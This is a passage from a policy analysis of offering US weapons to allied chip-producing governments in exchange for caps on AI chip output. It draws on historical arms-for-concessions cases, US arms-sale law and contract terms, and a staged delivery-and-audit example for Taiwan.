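Success rates also depend on which governments Washington approaches. The Cato Institute points out that some governments would agree without any weapons and others would refuse any offer, so arms can sway only those in between.

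Selection effects can distort the success rate of arms offers. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments would agree for nothing, 40 would always refuse, and 20 would agree only if they received weapons. If Washington offers weapons only to the 60 that don't already agree, its success rate is 33%, even though the weapons persuaded every government they could have. If it offers weapons to all 100, the rate rises to 60%, but two-thirds of the governments that agreed would have done so anyway.

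A negotiator therefore needs to know which group each ally belongs to. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China without receiving weapons, so it might accept some kinds of cap without getting anything in return. Taiwan rejected the 50-50 chip proposal within days, but the United States had not offered weapons in return.

### Why rich buyers may behave differently

Findings about aid may not apply to governments that pay for their weapons. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists the conditions that make a buyer dependent on its supplier: a serious threat, little weapons production of its own, few other suppliers, and a need for the supplier's parts and training. Paul (1992), in *Influence through Arms Transfers*, adds that dependence can be greater when a government relies on grants or loans. A government that pays cash is freer to buy elsewhere,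 and if Washington refuses to sell, American manufacturers lose the order.

By these tests, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on the United States much less than most aid recipients did. Taiwan is the exception because it has almost no other supplier, though it can pay.

Aid has another weakness that matters less here. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2014) argues that a government with a hostile neighbour uses American aid to arm against that neighbour instead of fighting terrorists, and has a reason to exaggerate the terrorist threat so that the aid continues. Washington wants Taiwan and Japan to arm against China, so its conflict of interest with them would be over the chips, not over how they used the weapons.

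According to research described in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (Miller, 2026), military aid influences partners most when it comes with conditions, but Washington rarely imposes them because it fears that the partner will turn to China, Russia or Iran. None of the four chip producers would make that switch. An American negotiator could therefore attach a condition with less fear of losing the customer to an adversary, though some orders might go to France or South Korea.

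### How allies get weapons without conceding anything

Loyal allies can also press Washington through what Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, calls "loyalty coercion". A junior partner complains that the United States is mistreating or abandoning it and warns that other allies are watching. Washington then sends weapons to protect its reputation. The tactic works only if American officials believe that their promises to different allies are connected, and it works best for a partner with a record of good behaviour.

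Spindel's main example is Taiwan, which had offered its bases for the Vietnam War. In the 1970s, American officials wanted closer relations with Beijing and knew that arms for Taiwan would get in the way. Taiwan's leaders kept reminding them of its loyalty. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, Washington approved production of the F-5E fighter in Taiwan. US arms sales to the island rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though Washington broke off formal relations in between. Henry Kissinger said that the United States did not need Taiwan, but he worried about how other countries would react to a sudden reversal.

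Pakistan tried the same approach and failed. It was also courting China, so it could not credibly claim to be a loyal ally, and it had to ask for the F-104 fighter seven times between 1959 and 1961.

Two cases can illustrate the tactic but cannot show how common it is. Spindel attributes to Taiwan a warning that a "Vice Premier Teng" gave Kissinger in October 1975, but the official was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, from the government in Beijing. Other documents still support Spindel's wider argument, since they show American officials worrying about their reputation.

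Joint training and shared equipment can add to an ally's influence. War on the Rocks describes how they make the US military depend on the ally's success, and how the ally can use that dependence to argue for more weapons.

Japan's early Tomahawks fit the reverse leverage pattern, because Japan asked for faster delivery in 2023 and got it without making any known concession. If the United States now made the missiles conditional on limits on chip equipment, Japan could complain that an ally was bargaining with its defence, and South Korea and Australia would notice.

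### South Korea's missile limits, 1979–2021

South Korea's missile agreement is the best precedent for a chip cap, because an ally accepted a numerical limit on what it could make and kept to some version of it for 42 years.

In 1972 the United States let South Korea copy the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, according to CSIS. South Korean engineers turned it into a missile for striking ground targets, and after three failures it flew successfully in September 1978. Seoul never deployed it, at Washington's request. American officials were wary because, as NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* notes, the agency that developed the missile had also tried to start a secret nuclear programme.

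In 1979 the United States agreed to let South Korea buy American materials, components and technology for its missiles if Seoul limited them to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms, according to the Crisis Group. Janes also gives the 500-kilogram figure, but System Planning Corporation's *Non-Proliferation Issues* puts the weight limit at 300 kilograms. The original understanding was classified, which may explain the disagreement.

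The next table shows how the limits changed. It mostly follows the Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020). Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* puts the increase to 300 kilometres in 1997 instead of 2001.

| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km range, 500 kg payload | American fear of a nuclear-armed missile |
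| 2001 | 300 km, 500 kg | South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict missile exports |
| 2012 | 800 km, 500 kg | North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
| 2017 | 800 km, no payload limit | North Korean missile and nuclear tests |
| 2020 | Same, but solid-fuel space rockets allowed | Seoul wanted cheaper launches for surveillance satellites |
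| 2021 | None | Presidents Biden and Moon ended the guidelines on 21 May |

The United States supplied technology first and continued to supply it while South Korea kept to the limits on its missiles, and neither side clearly defaulted. In the late 1980s American officials suspected that a newer South Korean missile broke the agreement, and inspectors examined it in 1990. They found that its range was within the 180-kilometre limit but that South Korea could modify it to reach 250 kilometres. South Korea then lobbied for years for looser terms instead of openly breaking the old ones.

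The limits also became easier to work around. They did not stop South Korea from developing cruise missiles with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. After the payload limit was lifted in 2017, South Korea tested the Hyunmoo-4, a ballistic missile that reportedly carries two tonnes for 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment notes that it would fly much farther with half the weight. A cap on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness if it did not also limit how powerful they are.

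South Koreans increasingly resented the agreement. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* calls it humiliating and discriminatory, since countries such as Japan and Germany could freely develop their own missiles. Seoul also argued that the limits held back its space industry, and in 2020 a security official there compared launching small satellites on liquid-fuel rockets to delivering a bowl of noodles with a ten-ton truck.

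South Korea's missile bargain was easier to keep than a chip cap would be. Its missile makers needed American parts, so Washington could slow the production it wanted to limit. A government agency developed the missiles, so no company lost a profitable export business. President Park Chung-hee was a dictator and could accept a secret limit without persuading a legislature. South Korea also relied on American troops for its survival, so the technology it received does not fully explain its restraint.

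Even with these advantages, the original limit lasted only 22 years, and Washington agreed to every change that weakened it. As North Korea became more dangerous, the United States had its own reasons to want a better-armed South Korea. It might similarly want allies to make more AI chips, since American companies buy most of them.

### F-16s and Pakistan's nuclear programme

In 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. It also offered 50 F-5E fighters if Pakistan would open its uranium enrichment plant to international inspection, according to Paul. Pakistan refused, and some American officials then suggested offering a better aircraft, the F-16.

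The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 greatly improved Pakistan's bargaining position, because Washington needed Pakistani territory to send weapons to the Afghan resistance. President Zia ul-Haq dismissed a $400 million aid offer as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion of military and economic aid and agreed to supply 40 F-16s. Pakistan also won more advanced electronics and air-to-air missiles than Washington had first proposed. The first six F-16s came from American and European stocks so that they would arrive within a year, and Pakistan then persuaded Washington to deliver the first of them sooner.

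Reagan's officials argued that a Pakistan with good conventional weapons would have less reason to build nuclear weapons. In 1984 Reagan asked Zia to keep uranium enrichment below 5%, enough for power stations but not for bombs. Pakistan reportedly went on producing weapons-grade uranium, and American intelligence confirmed it. Reagan still offered Pakistan another $4.02 billion in 1986.

Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid and arms sales to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certification until Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush refused to sign it, and the aid stopped.

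Pakistan had ordered 71 more F-16s by then. It had paid about $658 million for 28 of them, which the manufacturer built and the US Air Force stored in the Arizona desert. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That December, the US government agreed to settle the dispute with about $325 million in cash and up to $140 million in goods, including wheat.

The United States delivered aircraft first in this case, and Pakistan never showed the nuclear restraint that Washington wanted. Pakistan ordered the later aircraft when the Pressler Amendment was already law, so it had been warned. But it could fairly complain that Washington kept both the planes and the money for eight years.

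In return for the weapons, Pakistan did what Washington wanted most at the time and kept supplying the Afghan resistance despite the risk of Soviet retaliation. Paul also thinks American influence was one reason Pakistan had not openly tested a bomb by 1992, and that the 1990 cutoff had a modest effect. Pakistan admitted that it could build a nuclear weapon and proposed regional talks on banning such weapons. Withholding arms may therefore have achieved slightly more than supplying them, but Washington did so only after it needed Pakistan less.

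### The UAE's recognition of Israel and the F-35s

The UAE is more like the chip producers than Pakistan was, because it is rich and pays for its weapons. In August 2020 it agreed to establish relations with Israel, and Israel suspended a plan to annex parts of the West Bank. The UAE signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September. The published terms did not mention weapons, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denied having agreed to an American sale of F-35 fighters to the UAE.

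The connection between the arms sale and the UAE's agreement with Israel was still fairly clear. The UAE had wanted the F-35 for years, and no Arab state had it. On 10 November 2020 the Trump administration notified Congress of a $23.4 billion package, which Secretary of State Mike Pompeo linked to the agreement. The package included up to 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion, up to 18 armed drones for about $3 billion, and $10 billion of munitions. A Senate attempt to block the jets failed by 49 votes to 47. The UAE signed for the aircraft on 20 January 2021, the last day of Trump's first term.

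The Biden administration paused the sale for review, then said in April 2021 that it would go ahead. It wanted assurances about how the UAE would use the jets and protect their technology from China, because the Chinese company Huawei was supplying Emirati telephone networks. In December the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on its use of the aircraft, and cost. Earlier that month it had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, though its defence ministry said the Rafale would complement the F-35, not replace it.

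The UAE acted first and did not get the jets that had seemed to be its reward. Neither government clearly broke a promise. After Emirati officials thought they had a deal, Washington added conditions that the UAE would not accept. Spindel argues in *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?* that arms transfers signal political alignment, which may help explain why Washington cared so much about the UAE's ties to China.

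The UAE kept its embassy in Israel even during the war in Gaza. Recognizing Israel had brought it trade, investment and access to Israeli technology, and continuing to do so cost little money. The case is therefore stronger evidence that governments easily keep commitments that still suit them than that an offer of F-35s has much influence.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, helps explain the UAE's response. It argues that how a client reacts when a supplier holds back weapons depends on whether the client can get them elsewhere and whether it thinks the supplier cares about its security. The UAE could turn to France. Taiwan would have far fewer choices if its weapons stalled, but it could respond by letting TSMC's factories return to full production.

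### What the record implies for a chip cap

A chip cap has some of the features that helped earlier trades succeed. Washington would make a promise instead of a threat and ask for something specific. It could also check compliance more easily than it could in Pakistan, since an ally that agreed to a cap would let inspectors into its factories.

However, better inspection would not have saved the Pakistani bargain, because American officials already knew about the enriched uranium. They continued the aid because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. The United States now needs Taiwan, Japan and South Korea against China. If Samsung exceeded its quota in 2031 while North Korea was testing missiles, a president would be very reluctant to withhold South Korea's interceptors. An ally that expected to receive its weapons anyway would have less reason to obey the cap.

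The South Korean missile limits lasted partly because Seoul kept needing the missile parts Washington supplied. Few weapons create the same dependence. Once Japan has its Tomahawks, it needs only parts and support, and delaying those would not slow its chip equipment makers. Fuel for South Korea's approved submarines would be closer to the 1979 bargain if the boats needed regular refuelling. The closest equivalent to the missile parts, though, would be the American tools and software that chip factories use. Cutting those off would be coercion, and South Korea's resentment of the missile limits suggests that allies would resent it too.

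The biggest difference between a chip cap and the commitments that lasted is cost. Recognising Israel cost the UAE little each year, and the missile limits cost South Korea little until its space industry grew. In the worked example for Taiwan, a cap would cost TSMC $9.2 billion a year. If the promised weapons stalled, as the UAE's F-35s did, Taiwan's government would have a strong reason to abandon the cap. It would also remember that one president approved the Emirati sale and the next reopened the terms. If a cap raised chip prices enough to protect the producers' profits, most of the cost difference would disappear.

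Earlier trades also needed only one government's consent. If each of the four allies had Sislin's average 42% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all four would agree would be about 3%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be 41%. In practice, each ally would be more likely to agree if the others already had. South Korea had no such reassurance about the missile limits, because they applied to it alone while North Korea kept building missiles.

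## Writing the terms: approval, conditions and order of delivery

A president can offer an ally most weapons without a vote in Congress, but guaranteeing a delivery date is much harder, because the standard sales contract gives only estimated dates and lets Washington stop deliveries. An ally that agreed to limit its AI chip output would therefore want a second agreement that sets out who acts first and what happens if a shipment is late.

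### Decisions inside the administration

An ally can ask early on for prices and delivery estimates, but the Defense Security Cooperation University, which trains the officials who run these sales, teaches that these figures are not an offer to sell. The United States makes its formal offer in a Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA).

Before making that offer, the Pentagon and the State Department decide whether the ally may have the technology. They consider how well the ally protects secrets and what an enemy could learn from a captured weapon, and they may approve only a simpler version. President Trump's April 2025 order, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, called for a plan to combine these approvals. It also requires the Pentagon to ensure that priority sales would not significantly harm the readiness of US forces. An offer of Patriot interceptors from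 American stocks might fail that test today.

Long-range missiles face a further check under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 governments to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category, Category I, covers missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces these figures to a Pentagon working group in 1983, which based the payload on the estimated weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the range on the size of the Korean theatre. Governments usually treat the Tomahawk as Category I. ATACMS falls below the threshold because its warhead is much lighter.

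Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a strong presumption against any Category I sale and approve one only rarely, after the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the missile. But each government makes its own final decision, so a president can approve a Tomahawk sale without the other members' consent.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, but Taiwan does not. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) allowed more flexibility for some partners but kept a general policy against helping non-members acquire Category I missiles. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to reconsider the Category I restrictions. Since September 2025, the State Department has reviewed drone exports in much the same way as fighter aircraft, according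 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. CSIS considers the change far too small because the presumption against selling missiles remains.

The guidelines are stricter about production facilities and ban any transfer of those for Category I systems. It would therefore be much easier for Washington to license Japan to build more interceptors than to help it build Tomahawks.

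### What Congress can stop

Once the administration has settled on a sale, the State Department describes it privately to the foreign affairs committees of both houses. This informal review begins 20 to 40 days before the formal notification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The chair of either committee, or its senior member from the minority party, can place a "hold" on the sale by objecting.

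A congressional hold has no legal force. Administrations have traditionally respected holds, but the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes how Trump bypassed them in 2025 for sales to Israel and the UAE. In June 2026 the State Department went ahead with a sale of more than $700 million of equipment to Turkey despite another objection. It declared no emergency and gave no written reason, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress on Arms Sale*.

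The law requires the administration to formally notify Congress of sales of major weapons worth at least $14 million and of other defence goods and services worth at least $50 million, then wait 30 days before issuing the LOA. For NATO members, Japan, South Korea and a few other partners, but not Taiwan, the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million and the wait is 15 days. *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (Shetty, 2025) reports that a House committee voted 27 to 23 in July 2025 to raise the thresholds, but any arms offer large enough to influence a chip producer would exceed the proposed thresholds anyway.

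A president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did this in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. In May Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration's latest emergency declaration covered more than $25 billion of arms. Only one of those sales included weapons ready for immediate export, according to his office's *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin* (2026).

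Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 1986 President Reagan vetoed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Reagan had dropped Stingers from the sale before the vote, so opposition in Congress can change what a buyer receives even when the sale goes ahead.

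Congress has two stronger powers. It can pass an ordinary law to block or change a sale at any time before delivery, so a buyer facing a five-year wait runs that risk for all five years. It can also refuse to help pay for the weapons. In 2016 members objected to using American military aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16s. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired that May when Pakistan missed the deadline to accept.

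A president can release technology, choose when to notify Congress and sign a letter of offer and acceptance (LOA) without a vote in Congress. Congress must fund large new grants or loans, and it must pass a separate law for a nuclear-powered submarine. Taiwan's held package needs only the president's decision and a 30-day wait before Washington can issue the offers.

### Whether a sale can depend on chip output

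American law probably allows a president to make an arms sale conditional on the buyer's industrial policy, because the Arms Export Control Act gives presidents wide discretion over whether to sell.

The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) goes further and makes arms sales a tool of American industrial policy. It gives priority to partners that invest in their own defence, have a critical role in US plans or "contribute to our economic security". An ally that built chip factories in America would fit the last criterion, but one that capped AI chip production would fit it poorly, because American companies would get fewer chips and pay more for them. A president would have to justify the cap on security grounds or rewrite the order. The order does not amend the Arms Export Control Act, as JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First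 Arms Transfer Strategy’* points out, so a later president could drop its priorities without Congress.

Taiwan is a harder case, because the Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to decide what to sell based solely on Taiwan's needs. Members of Congress could argue that a chip condition breaks that rule. A court would probably avoid ruling on such a foreign policy question, but the argument would help opponents of the deal in both countries.

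A president could put the chip condition in an executive agreement, which needs no vote but could easily be abandoned by the next president. Congress could give the condition more force by writing it into law. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments to win Senate support for selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, and Congress later required the president to certify that those commitments had been met before the aircraft were delivered. A chip law could similarly require the president to certify before each arms shipment that the ally was within its chip cap. But a president who badly needed the ally might sign regardless of the evidence, as happened with Pakistan, and one who disliked the deal could refuse to sign.

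### What the standard contract leaves open

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* treats prices and delivery dates as estimates. The buyer must pay the full cost even if it exceeds the estimate.

Washington can cancel or suspend a sale before delivery in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when the US national interest requires it, but it must then pay the costs of ending its suppliers' contracts. Under the same clause, stopping deliveries does not count as a suspension, so a president could hold back Taiwan's rocket launchers for a year without invoking the clause. The buyer can also cancel but must pay all the costs of doing so. Both governments agree to settle disputes through talks and not to take them to an international tribunal.

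These terms make it easy for Washington to withhold weapons from an ally that exceeds its cap. They give the ally no remedy if the weapons arrive late, so the chip agreement would have to provide one.

The chip agreement would also need its own definition of delivery. Under the standard terms, ownership normally passes to the buyer at the manufacturer's loading facility, so Taiwan could own a missile that was still in Arkansas. The agreement should count a weapon as delivered only when it is in the ally's territory with the ammunition, software and trained crew needed to use it.

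An ally could get firmer delivery dates by buying directly from the manufacturer, because a commercial contract can include penalties for lateness. This is now possible for more weapons. The State Department has cut the list of items that foreign governments must buy through the US government from more than 125 to 87, according to DiNanno's 2026 testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. But a manufacturer is unlikely to accept penalties for delays that the US government causes, and the ally would still need an American export licence.

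### Weapons first, limits first or matched stages

If the United States delivers the weapons first, the ally takes little risk, and its government can show voters what it received before asking chip companies to give up sales. But Washington then has much less to withhold and may never get the concession it wanted, as happened with Pakistan.

If the ally limits chip production before the weapons are delivered, Washington gets what it wants most without giving up any missiles. The ally loses sales at once and may wait years for the weapons, and in that time a US president could add conditions or send them elsewhere. The UAE, for example, recognised Israel before its F-35s were delivered and never received them.

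Delivering the weapons in stages, with each delivery followed by a further cut in chip output, reduces what either side can lose at one time. It also takes longer and gives the two governments more occasions to quarrel. People who expect dangerous AI systems within two or three years would object that a cap phased in over four years comes too late. They might prefer immediate limits, with Washington paying several billion dollars into an account that the ally could draw on if the weapons didn't arrive. Congress would have to provide the money first.

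### A four-stage example for Taiwan

The dates and quantities in this example are illustrative. Taiwan's AI chip output in 2027, measured in total computing power, counts as 100. Each January Washington delivers weapons, and Taiwan then keeps that year's output within the limit. Auditors report in December, and the next delivery goes ahead only if Taiwan has complied.

| Stage | Washington delivers | Taiwan's output limit for the year | TSMC's lost profit that year |
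|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January 2028 | 24 Mk 48 torpedoes on loan, plus signed offers for the held package | 100 | None |
| 2. January 2029 | 28 HIMARS launchers and 100 ATACMS missiles | 90 | $3.1 billion |
| 3. January 2030 | 54 HIMARS launchers and 200 ATACMS missiles | 80 | $6.1 billion |
| 4. January 2031 | 100 PAC-3 MSE interceptors | 70 | $9.2 billion, and the same each later year |

The lost profit comes from the earlier example, in which a 30% cut costs TSMC $9.2 billion a year at 2026 prices and sales. The launchers are the 82 in the HIMARS sale that Washington notified Congress about in December 2025. Taiwan expects them by the end of 2032. The ATACMS missiles would come from US stocks, and Washington would need to order the interceptors in 2027.

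The example is only about the order of the exchange, so it assumes that Taiwan wants the whole deal, either because higher chip prices cover most of the loss or because it values the weapons at far more than it pays for them.

By January 2031 Taiwan would have lost about $9.2 billion of profit and received all 82 launchers. If it had instead cut output by 30% in January 2028 and waited three years for its first delivery, it would have lost about $28 billion before any launchers arrived.

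Like the earlier example, this one leaves out growth. At TSMC's forecast growth rate, the first-stage freeze could cost more than all the later cuts. Taiwan would therefore probably ask for slower growth before it accepted a freeze, and for more weapons in the first stage.

#### Auditing the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count wafers at the foundry, memory stacks arriving at the packaging plants and finished chips leaving them, then check whether the three counts agree.

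Suppose each AI chip uses eight HBM stacks. If memory makers deliver 40 million stacks in a year and the packaging plants report 4.5 million finished chips, the chips account for 36 million stacks. The other 4 million should be in storage or among damaged parts. If inspectors can't find them, Taiwan may have made up to 500,000 undeclared chips.

This check would miss chips that use a different kind of memory. The auditors would also see how much each customer was buying, information that TSMC guards closely. Auditors from a neutral country might reassure TSMC more than American ones, since it competes with the American firm Intel.

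### Who could gain by defaulting

In the first stage, Taiwan could keep the torpedoes and refuse the freeze, but it would gain little and lose the chance to get 82 launchers early. Washington could abandon the deal after obtaining valuable information about TSMC's factories, which is another reason to use neutral auditors.

Taiwan has more to gain by quitting in the second stage, when it could keep the first 28 launchers, return to full output and save $3.1 billion in a year. However, it would still have some reason to continue, because it would want the other 54 launchers and the interceptors. Washington would have little reason to stop, because most of the reduction in output would still be to come.

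In the third stage, Washington is more likely to default. Taiwan would already have lost a year of sales it could not recover, and the US Army might want the launchers and missiles for a war. Washington could delay delivery and hope Taiwan kept its limit in the meantime.

After the fourth stage, Taiwan would have all the promised weapons and could regain $9.2 billion a year by leaving the deal. Washington could not easily take the weapons back, but it could withhold spare parts, software and ammunition. Taiwan depends on this support for years after a delivery. In October 2026 the US Air Force hired General Atomics to support Taiwan's MQ-9B drones until August 2029, and another contract for F-16 engine parts runs to September 2036, according to O'Connor and colleagues. Withholding support would take effect slowly, though, and would weaken Taiwan against China.

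Washington could avoid a final delivery by sending, for example, another 50 interceptors each January as long as Taiwan stayed within the cap. At the US price, they would cost about $195 million a year. Taiwan would have to value them at 47 times that price to make up for TSMC's lost profit. The cap would therefore not last unless higher chip prices or other payments covered most of the loss.

Taiwan could not fully reverse its concession either. If TSMC left a production line idle for a year, skilled staff would find other jobs, and customers might redesign their chips for Samsung or Intel and not return quickly once TSMC resumed full output. Using the line for other chips would keep the staff employed, but TSMC could then switch back to AI chips within months, so Washington would have less time to respond if Taiwan left the deal.

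### How the deal could fail

The table lists five ways a deal could fail, with an early sign of each.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally's parliament does not fund the weapons | An LOA nears its deadline without a budget vote | Put the weapons money and the chip cap in one bill | Opponents can block both at once |
| Production is late | No manufacturing contract, or one that ends after the promised date | The US government buys the weapons in advance | Congress must fund it, and other buyers may wait longer |
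| Washington diverts deliveries to a war | Emergency sales to countries near the fighting | Place finished weapons in the ally's territory early | US forces have fewer weapons in the meantime |
| A new president or Congress rejects the deal | Candidates attack it, or Congress adds restrictions to spending bills | Write the terms into law and deliver more before the election | Congress can repeal the law, and early delivery leaves less to withhold |
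| Companies move AI chip production outside the cap | Orders for chipmaking machines and memory rise in uncapped countries | Cap each company's worldwide output | Companies based outside the deal can still expand |

#### Spotting late production

Manufacturing contracts give better warning of a delay than official delivery schedules. In December 2025, the Pentagon ordered 55 infrared sensor pods for Taiwan's F-16s. The contract runs to June 2031, and work began before the Pentagon and the manufacturer had agreed on a final price. If a chip agreement had promised all the pods by 2029, Taipei could have seen the delay coming more than three years before the deadline.

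Trump's February 2026 order requires the government to publish quarterly statistics on how arms sales are progressing. These will combine many sales, so they won't show whether one ally's missiles are late. The chip agreement should give the ally the contract dates for each promised weapon and monthly production figures.

#### Keeping weapons out of another war

Weapons stored on an ally's territory are safe from diversion only if the ally owns them. The United States has long kept its own munitions in Israel, partly for Israel to use in an emergency, and it sent artillery shells from that stockpile to Ukraine in 2023. If the United States kept ownership of interceptors stored in Taiwan, a president could similarly move them to the Middle East.

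Transferring ownership early brings back the weapons-first problem. As a compromise, the United States could give Taiwan the launchers outright but keep some of their missiles under joint control until auditors confirm the next cut. But China might see the missile stores as an American base, and joint control could slow Taiwan's response to an attack.

#### Relaxing the cap when weapons are late

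The chip agreement could compensate an ally automatically for late weapons. In the example, Taiwan would postpone its next cut in chip output until the weapons arrived. If they were more than six months late, it could also raise output by ten points. This would give Washington a reason to protect Taiwan's place in the production queue, and Taiwan would not have to accuse the United States of breaking its word.

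Under this rule, a fault in a missile factory would lead to more AI chips, and those chips would remain after the missiles arrived. Taiwan might also prefer the extra chip sales and slow down its own paperwork or acceptance tests, so the rule should exclude delays that the buyer causes.

The third weakness arises if the other allies have joined the cap. Taiwan could not use its permission to make more chips if South Korea kept limiting HBM, so the compensation would be worthless. If South Korea relaxed its limit too, a delay to Taiwan's launchers would loosen the cap for everyone. The United States could instead compensate Taiwan in cash for late weapons and leave the cap unchanged, but Congress would have to set the money aside in advance.

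#### Elections

The second delivery in the example is due in January 2029, when a new president takes office. Moving it to November 2028 would be safer for Taiwan, but the later stages would still depend on the new administration.

A law requiring each delivery would bind a new president more firmly than an executive agreement would. It would also give members of Congress who disliked the cap a specific provision to attack every year. In Taiwan, a new majority in the legislature could repeal the cap after most of the weapons had arrived. The two countries could reduce these risks by seeking support from both main parties in each country before signing, though the talks would take longer and probably become public.

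#### Production outside the cap

Secret factories are a lesser danger. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build one that makes frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

A company is more likely to expand openly in a country that has not joined the agreement. A worldwide cap on TSMC would stop it from replacing Taiwan's lost output abroad, but Samsung, Intel or SMIC could still take its customers. The allies could limit exports of chipmaking machines to uncapped countries. That would impose a further cost on ASML and Tokyo Electron, which would then need compensation too.
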